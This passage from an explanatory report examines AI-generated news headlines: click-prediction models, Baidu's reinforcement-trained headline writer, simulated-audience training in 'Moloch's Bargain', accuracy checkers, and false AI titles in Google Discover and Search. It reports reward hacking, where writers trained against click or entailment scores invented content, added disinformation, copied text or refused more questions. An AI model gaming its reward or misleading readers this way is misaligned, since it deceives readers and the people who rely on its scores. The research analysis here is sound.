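A rough calculation shows how much of a high score can be error. If predicted and true appeal both follow bell curves and have correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the click model picks the better headline is

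1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A click model that is right 74% of the time has a correlation of about 0.68 between its scores and headlines' true appeal. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 headlines, that headline's score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true appeal will be only about 1.7 above. Training can widen this gap by leading the headline writer to produce headlines unlike any in the logs, where the click model's predictions are least reliable.

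### Using a click model only to choose

The more cautious approach leaves the writer unchanged and uses the click model to choose among its headlines. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, did this in 2023 for emails that each promoted one user's post. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) call this rejection sampling in *Let AI Entertain You*. A language model writes a subject line, and the click model determines whether the email uses it or the old default, the opening words of the post.

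ChatGPT's subject lines did badly without the click model. "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got only 56% of the click-through rate of "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which ends before any mention of chickens. Sending everyone ChatGPT's lines reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5%. The team then told ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it, partly to stop it inventing things, and the loss shrank to 2.8%. Letting the click model choose between the extract and the post's opening words raised visits by 1%.

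A higher predicted score did not always mean a better result. Choosing from five of ChatGPT's lines instead of taking the first raised the average predicted score by 42%, but a live test showed no clear benefit from the extra candidates. Zeng and colleagues thought a technical difference in that test might have added noise. They also fine-tuned a writing model on past winners. Its lines scored at least as well as the opening words in 84% of cases, but 72% of those lines were copies of the opening words.

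Copying does no harm to accuracy, but training against predicted clicks could also lead a writer to invent facts, which is more serious. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that writes phone notifications for videos in several styles and uses a click model to pick one. In live tests, click-through rate rose by 14% for the notifications it replaced. The team also explored training the writer against the click model. Clicks depended heavily on details such as celebrities' names and specific numbers, and the team concluded that training could amplify this until the writer made things up. They considered that unacceptable and used the click model only to choose between notifications. They don't report how often the writer invented facts in their trials.

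A click model that only chooses among candidate headlines can't introduce an error that none of them contains, but it can still choose the only one with an error, such as an invented celebrity.

### How often click models are right

In August 2026, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues compared two kinds of click model on 3,263 headline tests in *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*. One was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took all the headlines in a test as input and predicted the winner. The other was an embedding model, which turns each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning and estimates a CTR from them. The table compares their results with those of other click models.

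| Study | Task | Type of click model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Better of two email subject lines | Small language model | 67% |
| Bie and colleagues | Better of two notifications | Small text classifier | 74% |
| Jung and An | Better of two clearly separated headlines | Language model, 0.6 billion parameters | 83% |
| Jung and An | Better of two clearly separated headlines | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 87% |
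| Sirsat and colleagues | Best headline in a whole test | Embedding model | 43% |
| Sirsat and colleagues | Best headline in a whole test | Language model, 0.6 billion parameters | 36% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Sirsat and colleagues don't give the chance rate for whole tests, but guessing scored 33% on the Upworthy tests used for LOLA. If their tests were similar in size, the small language model was barely better than chance. They also give 3,263 as both the size of their dataset and the number of tests they scored, so it is unclear how many tests the models learned from.

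The comparison does not show that embedding models are better in general. Jung and An found the opposite order on Upworthy pairs, where a language model beat an embedding model of the same size by 83% to about 75%. Their language model scored each headline separately. The one in the August study had to write the number of the winning option, and about 2% of the time it gave a number that matched no option.

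For training a headline writer, the small language model's mistakes matter more than its overall accuracy. Sirsat and colleagues report, without giving a count, that it often favoured clickbait such as "You won't believe this", although readers in their data often preferred clearer and more informative headlines. A headline writer trained against this model would learn to write clickbait that readers didn't want.

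Reading time would be harder to predict than clicks. Jung and An trained a model to tell from captions which of two short videos a user had watched for longer, and it was right only 56% of the time.

### Baidu's headline writer

In September 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, described a system that trains the headline writer against predicted clicks (*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*). They tested it on a feed with about 100 million daily users. The feed carries videos as well as articles, in categories such as drama and history, so the results are not specific to news.

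The team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples to write a list of different headlines for each item. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to train a click model on 8 million pairs of headlines from Baidu's logs, where one headline in each pair had a significantly higher click-through rate than the other. The paper doesn't report how often the click model picks the headline with the higher rate, or whether both headlines in a pair belonged to the same item. If they often didn't, the click model could have learned which subjects are popular as well as which wording attracts clicks.

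The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward tells it how well each one worked. The writer produces a group of outputs for the same item, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. As in DPO, a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. The reward for each headline is

predicted clicks + λ<sub>1</sub> × length + λ<sub>2</sub> × faithfulness + λ<sub>3</sub> × novelty,

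where the λs are weights. The system averages this over the list and adds a bonus if the headlines in the list differ from one another. The paper doesn't give the weights or explain how the length term works.

To score faithfulness, another model checks the headline against the item and returns 1 if it is consistent and safe, or a penalty if it isn't. Chen and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but the formula adds it to the other terms, so a false headline could still earn a high reward if predicted clicks and novelty outweighed the penalty.

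The novelty term rewards the writer for departing from the editor's title. It is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one headline into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose the editor's title is "Boiler failure shuts Marsh Lane School". The accurate "Boiler failure closes Marsh Lane School" needs 5 changes out of 39 characters and scores 0.13. The false "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" needs 13 out of 38 and scores 0.34, because it replaces the cause of the closure while the accurate one changes only the verb. The term is meant to stop the writer copying the editor, but it can't distinguish a fresh angle from a false claim, so the faithfulness check has to do that.

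When a new set of headlines goes live, a bandit algorithm tests it against the editor's title. Once there is enough data, a second model chooses a headline for each reader, using information such as age, education and interests. The table shows how each version of the system performed compared with the editor's titles.

| System | CTR | Effective impressions | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned writer alone | −1.50% | not reported | not reported |
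| Fine-tuned writer with bandit | +1.37% | +0.18% | +0.33% |
| Writer after reinforcement learning, with bandit | +2.28% | +0.53% | +0.60% |
| Full system with personal choice | +2.57% | +0.79% | +0.87% |

Most of the improvement came from testing headlines on readers with a bandit, which raised the CTR result by 2.87 percentage points. Training the writer against the reward added 0.91 points, and choosing headlines for each reader added 0.29. The paper gives no margins of error or exact test length, so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

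### Does longer reading time mean faithful headlines?

Chen and colleagues argue that CTR and dwell time rose together because the headlines match the content and are not clickbait. The argument depends on the meaning of dwell time, which the paper doesn't define.

If it is the average time after each click, people stayed slightly longer, which would count against the crudest clickbait. But the paper calls it "User Dwell Time", which could mean the total time each user spent reading or watching. That total would go up simply because people clicked more. With the same number of showings, time per click would change by a factor of

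1.0087 / 1.0257 ≈ 0.983,

a fall of about 1.7%. If the number of showings also rose by 0.79%, the fall would be about 2.4%. The extra clicks may just have come from people who were less interested, so a fall this small wouldn't prove that the headlines misled anyone. But it would remove the evidence that they didn't.

Even an increase in time per click would be weak evidence of faithfulness, since a misleading headline can also keep people reading. A direct check would compare a sample of the headlines readers saw with the items themselves. The paper's entailment scores come from an offline test of everything the writer produced for a set of items, but the live system picked the headlines that drew the most clicks, and those could be less faithful than the rest.

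### What happened without the faithfulness term

The offline test used a benchmark of 50,000 items. Chen and colleagues retrained the writer with parts of the reward removed, a method called ablation, and compared the results. The last column of the table shows how much wording the headlines share with the editor's title.

| Training | Predicted-click score | Entailment score | Overlap with editor's title |
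|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.16 | 75.66 | 44.09 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 | 30.92 |
| No faithfulness term | 12.79 | 47.32 | 11.65 |
| No bonus for varied headlines | 11.29 | 79.32 | 31.06 |
| Neither | 12.86 | 44.32 | 10.86 |

Removing the faithfulness term raised the predicted-click score by 12% and cut the entailment score by 41%, or 33 points, to 47. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, saying that the headline writer exploited biases in the click model and produced clickbait or invented content. The drop in entailment is very large, but they don't say whether the score is the share of headlines that pass or some other average, so a score of 47 doesn't necessarily mean that 53% of the headlines were false.

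The full reward did much better, capturing about 61% of the possible gain in predicted clicks over fine-tuning alone and raising the entailment score instead of lowering it. So if the reward also includes faithfulness, training for clicks doesn't have to make headlines less faithful, at least as this checker measures it.

Nobody tested the unconstrained writer on readers. Its higher score came from a click model, and it had been trained to raise that kind of score. Some of the 12% could therefore be prediction error, as with the singer's name in the wrong story. The experiment shows that unfaithful headlines can get high scores from a click model, but not that readers would click on them.

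The novelty term makes the cause of the drop harder to identify. When the team removed the faithfulness term, they kept the novelty term, so the writer was still rewarded for departing from the editor's title but no longer penalized for getting the facts wrong. The overlap with the editor's title fell by more than half. Predicted clicks may have caused most of the drop, as Chen and colleagues believe, but novelty may have contributed a good deal. Retraining without either the faithfulness or the novelty term would help to separate the two effects.

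The paper also doesn't give an entailment score for the editors' own titles. The fine-tuned writer stayed closest to those titles but scored lower for entailment than the writer trained with the full reward. Chen and colleagues say the fine-tuned writer was copying without understanding. But a copy of an accurate title should pass the entailment check, so perhaps some of the editors' titles overstated their items, or the checker was wrong about them.

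Advertising researchers have built a similar system. *Beyond Quality* (2025) trains an ad-headline writer on both predicted clicks and a quality reward. The click model uses 40,000 headline pairs, and the quality reward is based partly on people's ratings.

### *Moloch's Bargain* and simulated audiences

A developer without click data can ask language models to play the readers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences to train language models to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. The posts are closest to headlines, because the model had to turn a news article into a post that would get as many likes as possible. The prompt also told the model to stay "faithful to the facts".

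Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote two posts for each of 1,024 news articles. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated readers, each based on a short biography, who commented on the posts and chose the one they would like. The readers saw only the posts, so they couldn't check them against the article.

El and Zou trained the writers in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the readers' comments, which might help it learn what they liked about a post.

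The best-known result is that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure means that posts from Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of contests against posts from the untrained version, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from 17 to 49 in a test on 1,024 other articles. The increase is too large to put down to chance, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the disinformation check.

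The "disinformation" check covered only numbers and other quantitative claims, which GPT-4o was meant to flag if they were not in the article. It correctly caught a post that said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. It would have passed "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" because it contains no numbers. It could also flag a correct figure that the writer had worked out or knew from elsewhere.

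El and Zou compared the judge's decisions with human labels on ten posts it had flagged and ten it had passed, and the two matched on nine of each. Twenty posts are too few to validate a measure of something this rare. If the judge missed invented numbers in even 3% of the posts it passed, the number of missed posts would be about as large as the whole increase it found.

The result also varied between models and audiences. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the share of contests that each trained writer won and the share of posts with added numbers before and after training.

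| Audience | Writer | Training | Contests won | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
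| Demographic profiles | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.1% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

All eight trained writers won more than half their contests, but only three added numbers more often than before training. The rates before training also differ between the two audiences, even though the untrained writers had learned from neither, so differences of a percentage point or two can arise by chance. The rise for Qwen with text feedback appears with both audiences and is the most convincing.

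Competition for attention could plausibly encourage a writer to add numbers. Kuaishou's team found that specific numbers attracted clicks, and Jung and An cite an analysis of Upworthy's tests in which numerals raised the CTR by 5.2%. But a writer can also compete by using numbers already in the article, which would explain how Llama won more contests while inventing fewer numbers.

Simulated readers may not respond as real ones do. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained version 56% of the time. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten simulated characters with a prompt for one generic reader, using 188 Upworthy headline tests with clear winners. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel picked the winning headline 39% of the time and the generic reader 55%. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the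 figures were 42% and 62%. The panel did better in a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts, so simulated characters don't always make predictions worse. But a model trained to score well with a panel like this could learn to satisfy preferences that real readers don't have.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists El and Zou's paper. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, drew attention to it but didn't repeat the experiment, and no other group appears to have published a replication. A replication aimed at newsrooms would need to use real readers and check every claim in the headlines, including claims without numbers.

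## Automatic accuracy checks on headlines

A publisher can use automatic checks on AI-written headlines before readers see them. Some checks reject finished headlines, while others influence the wording as the model writes. The table lists four kinds, and its last column applies them to the invented story in which a boiler failure closed Marsh Lane School on the day of a critical inspection report.

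| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Headlines it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Headline and article | Supported, contradicted or neither | "Marsh Lane School shuts on day of critical inspection report"; the teasing 900-pupils headline |
| Clickbait classifier | Usually the headline alone | A probability that it is clickbait | "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School"; the inspection-report headline |
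| Language model as judge | Headline, instructions and sometimes the article | A verdict or rating, often with reasons | The inspection-report headline; without the article, also "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" |
| Steering during generation | An unfinished headline | New probabilities for the next word | Any false or misleading claim in a restrained style |

### Comparing the headline with the article

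Entailment scores come from models trained on large public collections of labelled text pairs. In one pair, "A man pushes a cart" follows from a longer sentence about a man in a beige jacket with a food cart. When such a model checks a headline, the article takes the place of the longer sentence.

*Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from these public collections because labelled examples of bad headlines are scarce. In one of its examples, a model wrote "Cambridge university to stop online lectures" for an article about the university moving all its lectures online. Most of the headline's words are in the article, so a program that only checked for shared words could easily pass it. The paper's system produces a verdict with a short explanation. A second classifier then produces another verdict from the explanation, and the system combines the two.

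*Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024) pairs 11,469 articles in five languages with machine-written headlines, which annotators with journalism degrees marked as supported, contradicted or neither. The best checker, a 13-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on this data, was right 74% of the time. The simplest model scored 63.7%, and its other reported score matches what a model would get by calling every headline supported, so the best checker was only about ten points better than no check at all. Newer models should do better. The labels are also uncertain, because the first two annotators agreed on only 74% of the headlines.

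The annotators also marked headlines that presented opinion or rumour as fact, and headlines that changed the story's emphasis by leaving out something important. A checker trained on the omission labels might learn to flag the inspection-report headline, which ordinary entailment training doesn't teach it to do.

A check that a headline fits its article's subject is much weaker. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) scored headlines partly with a classifier that judged whether each one belonged to its article. Experts noticed that Llama 3.1 had written a headline announcing the discovery of the "true cause" of the coronavirus's spread, though the article made no such claim. The published headline said only that superspreading events played a key role. The model's headline is on the right subject, so a relevance check would probably pass it.

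Some apparent false alarms are real errors that people overlooked. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful, but where five language models had each flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer reread 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Published figures may therefore understate the best checkers' accuracy, although a flag from one model is weaker evidence than a flag from five.

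### Detecting clickbait by its style

Clickbait classifiers score higher, but their task is easier. In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) combined a numerical representation of each headline's meaning with 15 features, such as superlatives, numerals and the word "you". Their classifier was right 91% of the time, compared with 84% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash with a few examples in the prompt.

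The classifier caught 90% of the clickbait and wrongly flagged about 8% of the other headlines. Half of the test headlines were clickbait, which is far more than most newsrooms would write. If only 5% were clickbait, the share of flags that were correct would be

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08) ≈ 37%.

The training data included headlines from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those sites' styles.

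Relying on style causes both false alarms and misses. Anđelić and colleagues examined Croatian headlines that language models repeatedly misclassified. The models wrongly flagged a headline that began with "Sensation" but named Bayern's new coach, and a factual one about the deaths of five American soldiers in Iraq. They missed a headline that translates as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which has a calm tone but doesn't say who "he" is.

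### Language models as judges

A language model can follow detailed instructions about what counts as misleading, but its judgments depend heavily on whether it is given the article. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate the headlines on five-point scales. Emotional wording with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings for the same event by 0.65 to 0.88 points. Adding the article cut this effect by 54% to 80%.

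Wording also changed how misleading the models rated a headline. A negative verb raised the rating by 0.33 to 1.06 points, while a version in the passive voice was rated less misleading than the objective headline. Some of this may be justified, because a loaded verb can mislead. But a model without the article has little to go on except tone and plausibility, so it may give a calm, plausible headline such as "Inspectors shut Marsh Lane School" a low rating even if it is false.

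Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, designed a check for headlines that are true but leave out crucial context. A model writes down what someone would conclude from the headline and its image, then what the full article supports, and compares the two. For the inspection-report headline, the model should find that a reader would think the report closed the school, when the boiler was the actual cause.

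They tested models on 1,000 headline-image pairs, half of them misleading. Most of the models in the table are versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads both text and images. The last row shows the 8-billion-parameter version after Li and colleagues trained it to make this comparison.

| Model | Misleading cases caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42% | 5% |
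| 8 billion, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| 235 billion parameters | 76% | 4% |
| 235 billion, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| 8 billion, trained for the task | 88% | 16% |

The reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before answering, raised many more false alarms. Li and colleagues attribute this to "overthinking" small inconsistencies. At the larger size, the reasoning version caught no more misleading cases than the version without reasoning.

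These results are encouraging for the kind of headline that other checks tend to miss, but they probably overstate how well the models would do in a newsroom. Two other language models labeled the cases, and the researchers kept only those they agreed on. That made the labels more reliable (human reviewers found them over 94% accurate) but removed many of the hardest cases.

### Six journalists assess the models' explanations

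If an editor acts on a model's verdict, the reasons for it matter too. Rony gave language models 60 headlines that three annotators had already judged, and asked whether each one was misleading and why. On the 41 headlines on which the annotators all agreed, GPT-4's answers matched theirs 90% of the time and Gemini 1.0's matched 68% of the time.

For each of the other 19, a model's score was the share of annotators who agreed with it. GPT-4 averaged 0.53 and Gemini 0.51. Guessing would average 0.50, and always agreeing with the majority would average only 0.67. The scoring method therefore explains part of the drop, but neither model did much better than guessing.

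Six journalists rated the two models' explanations for 15 of the headlines on a four-point scale. Clarity had the highest average rating, 3.5, and correctness averaged 3.1. The journalists' comments were more critical than their ratings. One explanation of a headline about vaccine effectiveness didn't mention that the study covered older adults. Another left out the suggestion of scandal in the word "illegal".

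Two journalism graduate students then scored the models' and the annotators' explanations from 0 to 2. For noticing missing context, the annotators averaged 1.7, GPT-4 1.2 and Gemini 0.9. For usefulness to an editor, the annotators averaged 1.6 and both models about 0.7.

One of the 60 headlines said pandemic deaths among pregnant Americans were "surging". All three annotators called it misleading, and one explained that the article didn't show how many of the deaths Covid had caused. GPT-4 labeled it accurate because the article said Covid had led to more deaths. GPT-4's explanation is clear and sounds reasonable, so an editor who hadn't read the article closely might well accept it.

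Both models are old and 15 headlines is a small sample, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The same comparison is still useful for testing a newer judge, because it checks whether the explanation identifies the problem as well as whether the verdict is right.

### Guided rewriting

Another approach is to steer the model while it writes. Aperstein and colleagues use a method called FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation). A language model writes a headline one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. FUDGE tries adding each candidate to the unfinished headline, and two smaller guide models score the result. The new score for each candidate is

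log(original probability) + λ<sub>pos</sub> × engagement − λ<sub>neg</sub> × clickbait.

The engagement score rises with the features the user asks for, such as a curiosity gap. The clickbait score runs from 0 to 1. The two λs set the strength of each guide.

Suppose the model gives "shocking" a 20% chance of coming next and "new" a 10% chance, and the clickbait guide scores the headline 0.9 with "shocking" and 0.2 with "new". If λ<sub>neg</sub> is 1 and the engagement guide is off, the penalty multiplies the first probability by e<sup>−0.9</sup> and the second by e<sup>−0.2</sup>, which makes the two words about equally likely. At this strength, which the paper's examples use, the penalty can change the odds between two words by at most a factor of 2.7. It also has less effect once the headline reads like clickbait, because every possible next word then gets a high score.

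To train the guides, Aperstein and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three of ten tactics for each. They also trained the guides on the opening words of each headline so that the guides could score unfinished text. In tests on similar data, a clickbait headline scored higher than a neutral one more than 99% of the time.

That result is less impressive because every neutral headline came from Reuters and every clickbait one from GPT-4o mini, so the guide could do well just by telling the two sources apart. Clickbait written by people or by another model might look different.

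The synthetic examples also mix changes in style with changes in accuracy. One Reuters headline said the White House budget chief "expects delay in hitting debt limit", meaning the government would reach its borrowing limit later. Despite instructions not to add facts, GPT-4o mini changed this to "reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which sounds like bad news. The guide learns that the second headline is clickbait, but not that its meaning has changed.

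The paper gives five sets of example headlines for the complete system, but no human ratings, click data or measure of faithfulness. In one set, the original is about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait penalty off, the system wrote a question about what was behind the "$450 Million Investment". With it on, the system wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the figure and hints at a problem that isn't in the original.

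Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes headlines more restrained and more faithful, but this example suggests the opposite. Neither guide takes the article as input, and the formula has no term for faithfulness. The method may help control tone, but a publisher would still need a separate accuracy check.

### Filtering before a click test

Suppose a model writes 1,000 headline variants and 5% of them mislead. A checker catches 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It stops 40 misleading headlines, passes 10, and also flags 95 good ones. Of the 865 that remain, the share that mislead is

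10 / 865 ≈ 1.2%.

The filter has removed about three-quarters of the inaccurate headlines, but 95 of its 135 flags are false alarms, so an editor who reviews them may get used to overruling it.

A click test run after the accuracy check can raise the share of misleading headlines again. The table shows how often the winning headline is misleading, calculated with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model and assuming that each test compares five variants. The first column shows how often a misleading headline would beat an accurate one in a test of just those two.

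| Misleading headline beats an accurate one | Misleading winners, no filter | Misleading winners, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 54% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| 67% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Always | 22.6% | 5.6% |

The filter cuts the share of misleading winners by roughly three-quarters in every row, but in the last row the click test brings that share back above the original 5%.

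The result could be worse in practice, because the ten misleading headlines that pass are the ones hardest for the checker to detect, such as the inspection-report headline, and readers may find those hard to spot too. Later steps may not correct this. At Baidu, for example, Chen and colleagues base the final choice purely on predicted clicks. A publisher could run a second, different check on the winning headline, which would take less work than checking every variant twice.

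### Using the checker as a training reward

The filter example assumes that the writer hasn't learned from the checker. If the checker's score becomes a training reward, as it did for Baidu's headline writer, the writer can learn which errors the checker misses.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a checker found supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the proportion of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, and fewer answers contained the correct information.

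The usual remedies reduced copying but made the model refuse more questions. A penalty for straying from the original model stopped the extra copying but raised refusals from 6% to 15%. A penalty for copying made the model decline 65% of questions. Both versions still scored higher on the checker than the untrained model.

These were long answers, and copying a few words into a headline usually does little harm. A headline writer could exploit an entailment checker more easily by being vague, because a vague headline makes few claims that need the article's support. If the reward also includes predicted clicks, the writer has a reason to make the vague headline teasing, like the one about the 900 pupils. It could also learn to imply a false claim without stating it.

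The earlier arithmetic for preference fine-tuning indicates the possible scale. Suppose training removes every error the checker can catch, while the misleading headlines the checker misses make up 1.2% of the total and beat accurate ones 54% of the time. With β at 0.1, one full round of training would raise their share to about 5.5%, and a second round to about 22%. The checker's reports would not show this increase, because it would pass all of these headlines. If the same headlines only went through a filter and a click test, the misleading share would be 1.3%.

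As before, this assumes that misleading headlines attract more clicks and that the writer can learn what the missed ones have in common.

Pham and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward to give credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. In a typical test, this cut the error rate in the model's own sentences by 38%. A similar rule for headlines might give credit only to those that state the main event and its cause, which would rule out the 900-pupils headline.

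They also measured errors with a different model from the one that supplied the reward, and people confirmed the improvement. These checks matter for any headline-writing model trained this way, including Baidu's.

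## Headlines rewritten by platforms

Publishers can check their own headlines, but people often see the stories on a phone or feed that another company controls. That company may put AI-written wording on a story that no editor at the publisher has approved. Google and Apple have both shown readers false AI-written statements beside the names of news organisations that had reported the story correctly.

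### From test to feature in Google Discover

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles that many Android users reach by swiping right on the home screen. In October 2025 Google added short AI-written previews of "trending topics" for users in the US, South Korea and India. Google's *New AI-powered features help you connect with web content* (2025) mentions tests in which the previews made it easier to catch up on stories, but gives no results.

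In early December 2025, Sean Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge, noticed titles in the Google Discover feed that the publishers hadn't written, most of them about four words long. *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* (2025) opens with "BG3 players exploit children", a title for a PC Gamer story about a trick in the video game Baldur's Gate 3. The test changed the wording of headlines, but Google described it as moving existing ones and called it "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users", according to Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good*.

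By 23 January 2026, Google was calling the AI titles a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Some titles were now longer, and Hollister saw less extreme clickbait than in December, partly because more of the feed carried publishers' own headlines. He had also started to get AI titles as phone notifications, which opened Google's Gemini chatbot when tapped.

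Google has since given AI text a larger place in the feed. In June, *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that UK users sometimes saw AI summaries in place of publishers' links. Each summary had about two sentences, followed by the logos of the outlets it cited. In October, Google was advertising jobs on teams that generate AI content for Discover, according to *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026). *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) reports that an internal roadmap describes a feed that could tell people about events before any article exists. Nobody could then check a title for faithfulness, because there would be no article to compare it with.

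### Topic titles or rewritten headlines?

Google told Hollister that the title on a topic card draws on coverage from several sites and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline". Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) accepts that this is strictly correct. The top of a topic card shows up to three outlets' icons and text such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping that text opens a list of the stories under their original headlines, and tapping the title opens an AI summary.

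However, the card also shows a picture from the first outlet it names, and tapping the picture opens that outlet's article. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) adds that the titles often link to just one story. Many readers will therefore mistake the title for that outlet's headline, whatever Google intends.

The table sets four of Google's titles beside what the publishers wrote.

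| Publisher's version | Google's title | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica on Valve's console-like Steam Machine: "don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | False. Valve had not announced a price |
| PCMag article explaining that a US ban on foreign drones was still in force | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | False. The article contradicts it |
| 9to5Google: "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | False. The article said the faster charger usually made little difference |
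| Wccftech on an AMD graphics card: "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Misleading. It omits that this was one shop's sales, and could suggest a faster card |

Spotting these errors doesn't require a subtle reading of the article, so an editor who had read it would probably have rejected all four titles.

Google's explanation may account for the drone error. The US Commerce Department dropped a plan to restrict drone imports only because another agency's restrictions had made it redundant. PCMag's article warned that some reports had misleading headlines about the decision. If Google's system combined those reports with PCMag's, it could have produced a title that agreed with several of its sources but not with the article it linked to. An entailment check against the PCMag article should flag that title, but a check against the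 whole group of stories might not.

Grouping also causes problems even when every source is accurate. Tobitt describes a UK example in which Google put stories from 14 outlets under a single summary about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Some outlets had written about her outfit, others about a dig at Ben Affleck or her relationship with her daughter. Nicola Agius, who oversees search and Discover at the publisher Reach, pointed out that the summary wasn't relevant to all of the stories. Google replied that users could open the full list of stories from the bottom of the summary.

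Some errors look like mix-ups, in which a headline that may be accurate for one article appears on another. Hollister found a card about Leia's 3D technology that linked to a TechRadar story about a different company, Visual Semiconductor. Another card, supposedly about a graphics chip maker, linked to a story about a memory maker.

### The test in Google Search

In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google was also testing AI-written headlines in ordinary search results. The defence about topics doesn't apply here, because each search result leads to a single page. Google replaced a headline about Microsoft renaming its Copilot products "in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". It also shortened a headline about a tool that "didn't help me cheat on anything" to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The shortened headline omits the article's main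 finding and could pass for an advertisement.

Google told CJR that it had used a language model to write the Copilot headline from text on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* notes that the article never used that phrasing. Google didn't tell readers in the search results that it had changed the headlines, and publishers couldn't opt out.

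Google has changed titles in search results for years, using rules rather than a language model. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles that found Google had changed 61% of them, and a later analysis that found 76%. The older system mostly picks from existing text, such as the headline at the top of the article or the wording of links to it. It can choose a poor title or cut one short, but it is less likely than a language model to add a claim that nobody made.

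Google described the Search test as small and narrow, and *Google's AI Is Rewriting Headlines* (Jungco, 2026) reported that the company had not approved it for wider use. In April Google told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments. According to 9to5Google, it also said that anything it launched from the test would not use a generative model. Publishers have some reason to doubt this, because Google called the Discover titles a small experiment about a month before it called them a feature. Unlike with Discover, however, Google has made a specific commitment about Search, and no report has shown it breaking that commitment.

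### Errors from shortening

Google's titles can look as if they were written to attract clicks, especially "Steam Machine price revealed". The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* notes that Google's own rules for Discover reject clickbait. PC Gamer adds that Google can demote sites that write "release date revealed" over articles that don't give one.

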